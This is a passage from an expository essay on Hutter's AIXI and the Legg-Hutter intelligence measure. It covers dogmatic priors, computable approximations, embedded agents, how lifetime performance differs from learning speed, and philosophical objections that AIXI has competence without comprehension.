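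That theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself. AIXI's mixture contains all computable environments, including the pair in which the first move decides everything, and no policy is self-optimising across all of them. The theorem covers related agents, each built for a narrower class. For them it is about as strong a guarantee as one could ask for, since no agent can be expected to succeed where every agent fails. Kim and Lee also cite Lattimore and Hutter's result that no deterministic policy can guarantee getting close to the best possible value in the long run in every computable environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, no such policy can guarantee a margin smaller than a quarter.

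### Rigging the reference machine

In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to turn out to be the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) undermined most of the evidence for this. Leike and Hutter studied what happens when someone chooses the reference machine badly. In prediction, a bad machine adds a fixed number of errors and the evidence eventually corrects it, but an agent that acts may never collect that evidence.

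In the two-button example, suppose the reference machine has a very short program in which red gives 0.5 as before, but the first press of green makes every reward 0 from then on. Let this program have a weight of 0.9, which leaves 0.08 and 0.02 for the other two. With ten rounds left, trying green now has an expected total reward of 0.56, compared with 5 for pressing red. A longer life doesn't help, because each extra round adds more to the value of red than to the value of trying green. All three programs predict the same reward for red, so pressing it never changes the weights. The agent therefore presses red for the rest of its life, even if green would have given 1 every time.

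Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which AIXI will follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount. They call the weights on such a machine a dogmatic prior, because the threat of hell makes the agent treat an arbitrary policy as doctrine. In a task that rewards the agent for predicting bits, AIXI could keep getting only one bit in three right, even though it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

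The machine also doesn't have to be very strange by the usual measure, the number of extra bits it needs to run another machine's programs. About ten extra bits are enough to make AIXI keep following any policy that earns more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

They also constructed a machine that makes every policy optimal for AIXI when the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds and two actions. Every program on this machine begins with $m$ bits that determine which of the agent's actions are swapped for the other action before they reach the environment. All patterns of swaps have the same length and so the same weight. For every program that rewards red, an equally weighted one therefore rewards green.

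The results also apply to the Legg-Hutter measure, whose ranking of agents depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine. Any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, ranks almost at the top under some choice of machine.

Pareto optimality is worthless as a criterion in this setting because every policy has it, even one that does nothing. A policy would lack it only if some rival did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a rival would have to choose a different action from the policy at some point. But some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

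### What survives

AIXI still has the highest score on its own machine and learns to predict the consequences of its actions. If it looks only one round ahead, it succeeds at predicting sequences on any machine, because threats about later rounds don't affect its choices. An agent using a mixture restricted to environments where every mistake is reversible also behaves optimally in the long run, as long as it looks further and further ahead. Leike and Hutter reasonably conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

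How much this matters depends on how unusual the bad machines are. An ordinary programming language can express "green brings nothing forever" about as briefly as "green brings 1 forever", so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out, and someone who wrote AIXI's environments in such a language probably wouldn't get a dogmatic agent. But this is only an intuition about ordinary languages, and there is still no agreed test of whether a machine is reasonable. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and proved that no such weighting exists. Another option is to require short translations to and from a trusted machine, but someone would still have to decide which machine to trust.

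One could instead make the agent explore more than AIXI does. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, does this and approaches the best possible value on average over time, whatever the reference machine. To do so, it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent can meet this long-run standard by walking into a trap early on, because once its actions make no difference, they are all optimal.

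Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, also explores at random. It has no model of the world and makes no plans. For each action, it predicts the total reward that will follow if it keeps behaving as it does, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee proved that its behaviour can come arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if the correct prediction rule is among those it considers. This condition is demanding because the correct rule depends on how the agent itself behaves. If it holds, an agent can do nearly as well as possible without explicitly planning over a model of the world.

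### A benchmark that nobody can run

If AIXI's lifetime is fixed, a program can print a series of guesses at its next action that eventually settles on the right one. But nobody can know when the guesses have settled, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as more of a definition than an algorithm.

*From AGI to ASI* compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for an engine. The comparison is a little generous, because an engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency and see how far a real one falls short, whereas nobody can calculate AIXI's score or how far below it a given agent is. AIXI is useful as a benchmark mainly because mathematicians can prove results about it, including some about which simpler agents approach it.

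Some of these agents score almost as well as AIXI without weighing any programs or planning anything. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, using a policy that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first $k$ rounds and acts arbitrarily afterwards. With a discount of 0.95 per round, everything after round 90 is worth less than 1% of the total. With two possible percepts per round, a policy using a table of about $10^{27}$ entries would then score within one percentage point of AIXI. No one could fill in that table, but it exists mathematically.

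Hutter's own computable version, AIXI*tl*, limits programs to a length of $l$ bits and a running time of $t$ steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. Without a check, a bad program with an inflated estimate would always be chosen, so AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. In each round it runs all of these and takes the action with the highest estimate. By these estimates, it does at least as well as any single program that passes the same test.

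The algorithm needs a computation time of about $t \cdot 2^l$ per round. For programs of 100 bits, it may have to run up to $10^{30}$ of them every round, and the initial search for proofs takes even longer. It also excludes good programs that lack a short enough proof that they never overestimate their reward. Hutter mentions another weakness, which is that the selected program can change from one round to the next, and the new one may struggle to continue the old one's strategy, much as it is hard to take over someone else's chess game halfway through.

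MC-AIXI was the first approximation of AIXI to learn anything interesting, and it came top in Legg and Veness's tests. Joel Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's mixture of all programs with a prediction method from data compression. Instead of searching every possible future, their agent sampled futures at random, a technique that had recently worked well in computer Go. According to Hutter, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. In 2012 he thought it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way, and he expected a variant of MC-AIXI to do so.

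*From AGI to ASI* concedes that Hutter's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. But it says that a language model that learns to predict huge amounts of varied text can be regarded as a limited version of Solomonoff's predictor, to which developers then add planning. The paper presents this resemblance as some support for the idea that current methods could take AI much further, though it says the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

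### An agent outside its own world

AIXI treats its environment as something it acts on from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is simulating them. AIXI's percepts can change what it does, but in the theory nothing in the world can damage or rewrite the agent.

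A physical agent may stop working before it learns how to survive. Hutter's 2003 example is a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good, so it has no time to learn about batteries. He concluded that such a robot would need some built-in abilities, as animals do, or a protected childhood. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett goes further and objects to any measure that treats intelligence as software alone.

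AIXI considers only computable environments (strictly, ones that a program can approximate from below), and no such environment can contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXIs meet, the true environment is therefore not among the hypotheses that either considers. The theorems about learning to predict all assume that the true environment is among those hypotheses, so they don't apply in this case.

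The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter tried this and found that, even in a very simple world where each percept copies the agent's last action, the agent never reliably learns the pattern for certain sequences of actions. It might never choose those sequences, so it is unclear whether it would fail in practice. A small change to the probabilities removes the problem in worlds without chance.

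They prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. It answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can consider environments that contain agents like itself. An algorithm that improves the longer it runs can approximate the oracle, which makes this version easier to approximate than the original. This version still assumes unlimited computation, so its implications for an agent that improves its own program are unclear. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to several agents that can reason about each other.

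### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI*, whose 14 authors include Hutter and Legg, describes a scale with AIXI at the far end, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach. Human-level AI, with roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks, is lower on the scale. Superintelligence is much further along than human-level AI, and the paper says it must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

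AIXI sets a limit on how much an agent can gain from its experience. Like the measure, it ignores how much computation is needed. In Hutter's example, AIXI has the public key for a message encrypted with RSA and needs very little further information to read it, because a short program can decode it. But that program may take longer than the age of the universe to run. *From AGI to ASI* therefore lists the physical and computational limits on real machines separately, and machines may reach those limits long before they reach AIXI's.

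The paper also accepts that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests narrowing the range of tasks to ones that interest humans now or will in the future, or choosing a different machine. Excluding tasks would invalidate many of the optimality results, so the paper treats the score as a guide rather than something to calculate.

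Its most useful advice is to compare AIXI with systems that have had the same experience. AIXI starts with none, so its counterpart is a learning algorithm with an untrained network, and the fair test is the total reward each collects over its lifetime. A finished language model has already been trained on much of the internet, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same data. Even then, a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the range of tasks grows.

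## How current skill, lifetime performance and speed of learning differ

Legg and Hutter's formula has no separate term for learning, but they consider it implicit in success across many environments. An agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it can do well in most of them only by learning which one it faces. AIXI, the agent with the highest score, learns from every round. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone changes the rules of chess. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

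### Does wide success require learning?

Ten hypothetical games have the same ten buttons. In each game, a different button gives a reward of 1 whenever the player presses it, and the others give nothing. A player that ignores its rewards averages exactly 0.1 per press across the ten games, because each button is rewarded in only one of them. A player that tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that works makes 4.5 unrewarded presses on average, so over 1,000 presses it averages 0.9955 per press.

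If a screen shows the number of the right button, a table with ten lines, one for each number, scores 1.0 without learning anything. Wide success therefore shows learning only if some environments look the same at first but call for different actions. The Legg-Hutter measure includes many such environments, so no agent can score well on it without responding to what has happened so far.

Even then, the agent does not have to learn in the ordinary sense. A designer could write a much larger table with an action for every possible history, starting with "if button 1 gave nothing, press button 2". The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a table that could hold a convincing conversation, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds. So their definition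 requires an agent to behave like a learner but does not specify how.

Behaving like a learner is hard to define. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as switching between simpler policies as the agent's history grows. The player that tries each button switches from "always press 1" to "always press 2" and so on, and stops switching when it finds the right one. But they prove that every agent fits a description like this, in infinitely many ways, including one that always presses 3. Suppose one policy presses 3 in odd rounds and 4 in even rounds, and another does the reverse. An agent that switches between them every round always presses 3, so a completely rigid player can be described as one that never stops searching. Abel and colleagues accept that an agent only behaves "as if" it were searching, and that many interpretations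 are plausible. Whether an agent counts as a learner then depends on which simpler policies the observer has in mind.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a firmer result about what a successful agent has to know. They consider an agent in a single environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe and reach. Each goal it receives has up to $n$ sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen, then the hall, then the front door. The agent's chance of achieving each goal only has to be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

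They proved that the agent's choices reveal how its environment works. The method is to give it either-or goals. For instance, a robot might have to make an unreliable switch work either at most 30 times in 100 tries or more than 30 times, and commit to one of these at the start. If it commits to "more than 30", the switch probably works more than about 30% of the time. Asking again with other numbers narrows the estimate. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, then

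$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals with up to 401 parts at least half as well as the best possible agent, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. But even a perfect agent reveals nothing useful about these probabilities if it only has to achieve immediate goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random.

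Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must have learned a model of its world, but their proof shows only that it must have one. The proof holds whatever the agent's training or architecture, so it would also apply to a robot whose engineers had programmed the model in. Legg and Hutter's inference is sound for their full measure, because no engineer could tell the agent in advance which of countless conflicting environments it will face. The inference weakens as the range of tasks becomes narrower and easier to predict.

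### Three agents

Current skill is how well a system performs a task now, regardless of how it acquired the skill. Lifetime performance is the total reward it collects from its first step, including while it is learning. Learning speed is how much it improves per unit of experience. A system can rank high on one measure and low on another.

Consider a task that gives a reward of 1 per step to any agent that has mastered it and 0 to any other. Agent A takes 10 steps to master it and agent B takes 100. Agent C has the skill built in and cannot learn.

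| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at step 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward at step 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over 1,000 steps, one task | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average over 100,000 steps, one task | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Average over 1,000 steps, new task every 200 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An examiner who tests the agents at step 150 will find no difference between them. Legg and Hutter say that most IQ tests have the same limitation. They measure what a person knows and can solve on the day of the test, so someone who learns quickly but has had little schooling may get a low score.

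Average performance over one long task is a poor measure of how fast an agent learns. An agent that takes $L$ steps to learn a task lasting $D$ steps averages $1 - L/D$, which approaches 1 for every learner as $D$ grows. After 100,000 steps, A's average is only 0.0009 higher than B's, although A learns ten times as fast, and both averages are lower than that of C, which never learns.

In the last row, the task changes every 200 steps, and nothing carries over from one task to the next. B now spends half its lifetime learning, and C earns nothing after the first task.

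But this works only if the tasks are new to the agent. If C's engineers know all five tasks in advance and build in the other four skills, C averages 1.00 and beats A again. With three of the five skills, it averages 0.60 and still beats B. This is the problem Chollet describes when he complains that engineers can "buy" skill for a system. An unexpected sixth task would show that C has only the skills its engineers built in.

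The Legg-Hutter score is a kind of lifetime performance, and how much it depends on learning speed varies by environment. If the reward halves with every step, A collects only about 0.1% of the total, because nearly all of it is gone after ten steps, while C collects everything. If the rewards start at step 1,000 and the agents can practise before then, A, B and C all get the maximum. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose that the examiner limit the number of rounds in each environment. This makes the test finite, but the examiner's choice of limit then partly determines how much a slow start lowers the score.

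### Where to start counting

The result depends just as much on where the count begins. A newly started AIXI could not answer a question in English, because it has never seen any, while a trained language model could answer at once. Concluding from this that the model is more intelligent would mean comparing A at step 1 with C.

This is why *From AGI to ASI* compares AIXI, which is itself a learning algorithm, with an untrained network and its training procedure, and compares a trained model with an AIXI that has been given the same data. In the first comparison, lifetime performance is measured from before training for both systems, so the network's total includes all the mistakes it made while it was still producing gibberish. This comparison favours systems that learn a lot from little data. AIXI should do very well because it uses Solomonoff's method of prediction, which makes the smallest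 total error on average over all computable environments.

In the second comparison, both counts start after training, which formally means at a later point in AIXI's history. Everything before that point becomes prior knowledge, and only what follows is scored.

Both comparisons are imperfect. An untrained network already reflects decades of work by engineers who tried out architectures and training methods. The training text is also mostly a record of what other people did, and *From AGI to ASI* warns that watching others is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. Even an AIXI that had read the whole internet might need to act for some time before it did well.

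### A newborn and an expert with amnesia

The question of when to start counting reward also arises with people. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, a newborn and the adult it grows into are the same agent with the same policy, at different points in one history. The policy covers how the child would respond to every possible upbringing. Comparing a child's intelligence with an adult's therefore amounts to comparing two points from which to start counting.

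A measure of lifetime performance depends on when it starts. If it starts at birth, years of helplessness lower the score. If it starts at 40, what the person learned earlier counts as prior knowledge, and they begin with far more current skill. Either a child or an adult could learn faster, depending on the task. Young children usually pick up the accent of a new language better than adults do, but an adult will learn the rules of a board game much faster.

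One could also start counting learning before birth. Natural selection over millions of years produced a baby's reflexes and its readiness to learn language. A biologist might call that a kind of learning, but then the system that learned is the baby's line of ancestors, and these abilities are priors for the baby itself.

After a brain injury, a surgeon might keep all her skills but forget every new event within minutes. Her current skill would be excellent, and a test of surgical knowledge would show nothing wrong. It is harder to say whether she could still learn, because she might understand a new instruction and follow it until she forgot it.

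A fourth agent learns as fast as A, in 10 steps, but forgets everything after every 50 steps. On a single long task it averages 0.80, while B, which learns more slowly but retains what it learns, averages 0.90. When the task changes every 200 steps, B falls to 0.50, but the fourth agent still averages 0.80 because it already has to relearn every 50 steps. A description of a learner should therefore include how long its learning lasts as well as how fast it learns.

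Suppose this agent also writes down what it has learned, and needs only 2 steps to read its notes after each lapse. Its average on the single long task then rises to about 0.95. The surgeon, likewise, can accumulate knowledge only with her notebook. Some kinds of learning can survive real amnesia, however. The patient known as H.M., who could not form lasting memories of new events, still got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

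### A language model with fixed weights

Language models usually work under conditions similar to the surgeon's. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and developers normally leave them fixed after that. Yet a model can often use a made-up notation after seeing a few examples in its context, the text it is currently working with. It no longer has what it learned from them when a new conversation begins with an empty context.

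*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains how a trained network can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. During training, the network works on one task after another, starting each with an empty memory. Training therefore favours weights that let the network adapt quickly to whatever task comes next. Once trained, it adapts through its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads.

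A system with fixed weights can still learn. AIXI's equation never changes as it learns, only its history does, and the same is true of any policy, including the one that describes a person. A better reason to doubt that a model learns is that its context is limited and temporary, while AIXI keeps its whole history forever. *From AGI to ASI* lists continual learning and very long contexts among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

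How fast a model learns in context also depends on its training. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyses a predictor trained on a mixture of tasks. An ideal predictor adapts quickly even to rare tasks. Its squared errors on a task that makes up a share $w$ of the mixture add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 7 for a share of one thousandth. Real networks only approximate this ideal. If a network's total loss per sequence is one bit above the minimum, the upper limit for that rare task rises to about 1,100, while the limit for a task that makes up half the mixture is only about 3.

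They also proved that errors on rare tasks can grow this steeply, although the extra error stays small when averaged over all tasks, weighted by how often each appears in training. A model may therefore do well on average and still learn some rare tasks very badly. The result also means that quick learning in context is partly prior knowledge, so a model that masters a task after three examples may be either learning fast or recognising a task that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

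A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open research problem. *From AGI to ASI* lists several results of this kind from AI systems, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. These results show very high current skill but are weaker evidence of fast learning, because a system may find a proof by applying methods from its training in a long search, with no new information from outside. It learns during the search to the extent that it works out why an approach failed and does better on the next attempt.

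If we count the model's life from the start of the conversation, it begins with enormous prior knowledge and some ability to learn, which it soon loses. If we count from the start of training, it has learned nearly everything it knows, but its learning looks slow because it learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If it keeps notes in files that it can open later, it is like the surgeon with her notebook.

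### Learning and learning how to learn

Some definitions of intelligence require more than learning. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the AI researcher Peter Voss asks for a system that can "improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". Agent A doesn't meet this standard because it takes 10 steps to learn its first task and would still take 10 to learn its hundredth.

Another agent might take 100 steps to learn its first task, as B does, but 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps to learn the next four. With a new task every 200 steps, it would average 0.70 over its first 1,000 steps, while B averages 0.50. The two agents perform the same on the first task, so detecting the difference requires measuring learning speed over a series of tasks rather than once.

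But even a series of tasks can't show why an agent learned faster. It may have changed its learning method, or it may have reused what it had already learned about something the tasks have in common. AIXI's method never changes, but it would still speed up on related tasks as it discarded the programs in which the tasks were unrelated. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, could rewrite any part of its own program once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. One has to examine how the two kinds of agent work internally to tell them apart.

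In a language model, the two kinds of learning happen at different times. Li and Teng describe an inner process that learns a particular task and an outer process that improves the inner one. The inner process runs in the model's context. The outer process is training, which engineers control and normally finish before the public uses the model. AI systems are beginning to take part in the outer process too. *From AGI to ASI* considers it plausible that they already help produce better training data for the next generation of models. Whether that is an AI improving its own way of learning depends on whether the next model counts as the same system.

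## The argument that AIXI has competence without comprehension

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score and learns from every round, yet some critics refuse to call it intelligent. They argue that it succeeds without insight, by trying everything and keeping whatever works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called success that does not rest on understanding "competence without comprehension", and applied the phrase to evolution and computers.

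### Cuckoos and clerks

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food that its foster parents bring. The extra food is a good reason to do this, but the chick doesn't know it. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), also compares the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to catch food with a lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons. People who make lobster traps understand most of those reasons and have explained them in a patent application, but nothing in the larva's brain or in natural selection represents them. In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Dennett makes the same point about a termite castle and Gaudí's Sagrada Família, which look alike, although only the church had an architect who planned it.

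His example from computing is Alan Turing's work. Before Turing, a "computer" was a person, often a woman with a mathematics degree, who calculated tables for navigation or gunnery. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Dennett describes how Turing broke this work into steps so simple that none required understanding. For instance, a clerk may struggle to tell ten nines in a row from eleven, but a machine can compare them by crossing off one digit from each number in turn until one runs out. Such a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what a number is.

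In a 2013 talk, *If Brains Are Computers, What Kind of Computers Are They?*, Dennett called "competence without comprehension" his "bumper sticker" for both Darwin's idea and Turing's. He concluded that understanding is an effect of the processes they described, not their cause. He thinks most people assume the opposite partly because schools teach children to understand things so that they will become competent.

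### The argument in four steps

No critic seems to have set out the whole case against AIXI in Dennett's terms, but several have stated parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A system is intelligent only if its success comes from understanding.
2. To understand a problem is to grasp structure that makes exhaustive search unnecessary.
3. AIXI succeeds by exhaustive search, because it weighs every program.
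4. AIXI is therefore competent but not intelligent.

Suppose two pupils add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time. The other notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the answer is 5,050. Both are right, but most people would say the second understood the problem better. According to this argument, AIXI is like the first pupil on an enormous scale.

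The critics have made their case mostly in online discussions. One accepted that a simple program could solve problems of every kind but said it would hardly deserve to be called intelligent. Another wrote that if a planet-sized computer passed for human by brute force, calling it intelligent would depart from how researchers use the word. The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* come closest to the claim about structure. They describe one view that real intelligence must exploit causal regularities and physical facts that AIXI discards by considering all programs, and an opposing view that AIXI defines the best possible behaviour and real systems approximate it. The notes present both as having merit.

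### Must success come from understanding?

Legg and Hutter reject this requirement. In their view, if two agents perform identically in every environment, it is of no practical concern that only one of them understands what it is doing. They aren't sure how to define an understanding that has no measurable effects. If understanding does improve performance somewhere, they say, their measure already reflects the improvement, because it covers all well-defined situations.

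Teachers care whether a student has understood the material or memorised the answers largely because a student who memorised will fail when the questions change. The Legg-Hutter measure already includes the changed questions, so this reason for looking inside the agent mostly disappears.

Even so, Legg and Hutter seem to share some of the critics' intuition. They write that memory and arithmetic tasks, which people once considered hallmarks of intelligence, are trivial for a machine and do not meaningfully test its intelligence. They add that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search. A critic could ask why brute force makes success at chess less impressive but not success at every task. The best answer is probably that the problem with a chess machine is not its method but that it can do nothing else. The engineer Ricardo Gudwin, whose definition of intelligence is close to theirs,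 still thinks that a tester has to examine a system's structure and algorithms as well as its behaviour.

Their measure also cannot detect a gap in AIXI's understanding. *The Problem with AIXI* describes an AIXI with a sensor pointed at its own memory chips. It can learn to predict what the sensor will show, but it always expects its future actions to follow from its present memories. It therefore never expects damage to its body to corrupt those memories, and it might let the chips overheat. An AIXI specialist replied that some of these worries are exaggerated, since AIXI can already consider any computable change to what its sensors report. But the theory does not allow for changes to the agent itself. "All well-defined situations" therefore leaves out the situation of every physical machine, which is that its surroundings can alter it, and an agent could get a perfect score without understanding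 this.

### Comprehension by degrees

The argument treats understanding and blind search as opposites. Dennett thinks that understanding is made of parts that do not understand anything. In his example, a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in that it reliably adds when it receives the command. Several levels up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At each level, an engineer can treat the level below as a part that does its job well enough. Eventually some combination of parts deserves to be called comprehending, but there is no exact point where this happens. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says he sorta understands $E = mc^2$.

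Dennett expects people to resist this, and he compares their position to the old belief that living things could not be made of lifeless parts. Cells contain trillions of proteins that move, copy and repair things without being alive, so he asks why comprehension should be the only ability that simpler parts cannot produce. He thinks the claim that a machine comprehends nothing becomes less persuasive as the machine becomes more competent.

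In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett argues that any account of learning or intelligence has to include something like natural selection, or it will assume what it is trying to explain. If he is right, insight may itself come from search. The pupil who noticed the pairs may have done so because her brain tried out several groupings before she was aware of any.

The same paper describes two idealised kinds of creature. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests actions on an internal model before taking them. AIXI is Popperian, because it works out what each program predicts for each action before it acts. Between the two is a rat that gets sick after eating something and then avoids anything that smells like it. Dennett calls this a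 crude substitute for a more comprehending model, because the rat is easy to trick. By that standard, comprehension depends on how good the model is, and AIXI's predictions are as good as its experience allows.

Dennett's view undermines the inference that AIXI cannot understand because weighing programs is a mindless activity, but it does not show that AIXI comprehends anything. He advises assuming that animals lack human-level comprehension until there is evidence for it, because competence without it is so common in nature. Someone who took the same approach to AIXI would want more evidence of comprehension than a high score.

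### The brute-force charge

AIXI's equation specifies which action to choose but not how to find it. Similarly, "the shortest route through ten cities" could be found by comparing all 3,628,800 possible orders or by a cleverer method. One of AIXI's defenders argued in an online debate that AIXI cannot be a brute-force algorithm because its definition does not include an algorithm. His opponent replied that Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI relies, lists every possible program and tests each one.

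People often describe AIXI as if it did work that way. In *AIXI* (2017), Yudkowsky and Muhia say that Solomonoff's method considers "all possible computable explanations", but they also compare AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, an idealisation that helps people understand more complicated cases. No machine could carry out the full sum over programs, so there is no fact about how AIXI gets its answers. The charge is fair against AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, which in every round runs every program that has passed its test.

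The same opponent argued that AIXI*tl*'s optimality guarantee depends on assuming that nothing is known about the problem. If every answer is equally likely and the agent learns nothing about the right answer from a wrong one, it can only try them all. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and learns from every observation, so these conditions do not apply to it.

Suppose AIXI has to add two whole numbers between 0 and 999 and is shown the right answer after each attempt. A program that stores the answers to all million possible questions in a table needs about 11 million bits, while one that adds might need a few hundred. Both fit the evidence after 50 questions, but AIXI gives the table almost no weight because it is so much longer.

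A closer rival is a program that adds correctly except on one question. It must specify the question, which takes about 20 bits, and the wrong answer, which takes about 11. Each program of this kind therefore has at most $2^{-31}$ times the weight of the one that simply adds. For any new question there are about 2,000 possible wrong answers, and the programs that give them have a combined weight of roughly

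$$2{,}000 \times 2^{-31} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of the adding program's. Counting only these kinds of program, AIXI is almost certain of the sum of two numbers that it has never seen together. It has generalised from 50 examples to a million.

Some researchers regard such compression as a sign of understanding. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for human in a typed conversation. David Dowe suggested also requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out machines that store their answers in a table. In 2006 Hutter launched a 50,000-euro prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The prize is based on the idea that the ability to compress well is closely related to intelligence, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* explains. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits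 for each character of English, while people needed only about 1 because they could use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument. Language models have since done better than that.

*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* reports that many argue learning algorithms only predict and do not understand. In the most extreme version of this view, computers manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean. But the review adds that neural networks can form hidden representations and produce new, seemingly theoretical variables, so the basis for denying that they understand is less clear. AIXI is a harder case because it never settles on one explanation. It keeps every program that fits the data, even absurd ones, though it gives those very little weight.

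The claim in the lecture notes that AIXI discards structure therefore seems wrong. The programs AIXI weighs include ones that contain objects, causes and physical laws, and these will gain weight in a world with such laws. AIXI just has no head start in finding them. A real machine needs one because it cannot consider every program, so the objection to brute force is largely an objection to unlimited computation. Definitions of intelligence that include limits on time and memory address that objection directly.

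### Block's table and Searle's room

Ned Block's conversation machine, the giant lookup table, would have to be enormous. If the other person chooses from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, a 20-turn conversation can go $10^{60}$ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block thought that any intelligence the replies showed belonged to the programmers who wrote them.

AIXI resembles Block's machine only in requiring impossible resources. Block's machine looks up its replies in a table, whereas AIXI starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and works out its replies from experience. If someone invented a new language, AIXI could learn it, but Block's machine could not reply in it unless its programmers had foreseen the language.

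Still, the Legg-Hutter measure barely distinguishes AIXI from a machine like Block's. Leike and Hutter's table of AIXI's actions scores almost as well as AIXI itself, so anyone who considers AIXI intelligent and the table unintelligent must be relying on something other than the score, perhaps where the answers came from. The table's answers had to come from AIXI, just as the answers in Block's machine had to come from its programmers.

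The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that John Searle devised his 1980 thought experiment to show that no digital computer can ever understand language or think. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a set of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the instructions and sends back correct answers, but he doesn't understand a word. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle puts readers inside the system and asks them to carry out the procedure themselves.

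A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* defends this reply and says that Searle's instructions were effectively a lookup table. On that reading, the room resembles Block's machine, but Searle meant his conclusion to hold for any program, including one that learns.

If the man followed the instructions for AIXI*tl*, he would run programs, compare their predictions with what came through the door and act on the highest estimate. The instructions would contain no Chinese, and everything the system knew about Chinese would come from its history. Searle would presumably still say that the man was only manipulating symbols, but he would say the same if the program used clever shortcuts and hardly searched at all. His argument, if sound, applies to every computer program, so it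 cannot show that exhaustive search is what prevents AIXI from understanding. And if the whole-room reply is right, the argument fails against AIXI*tl* too.

### Who gets the credit?

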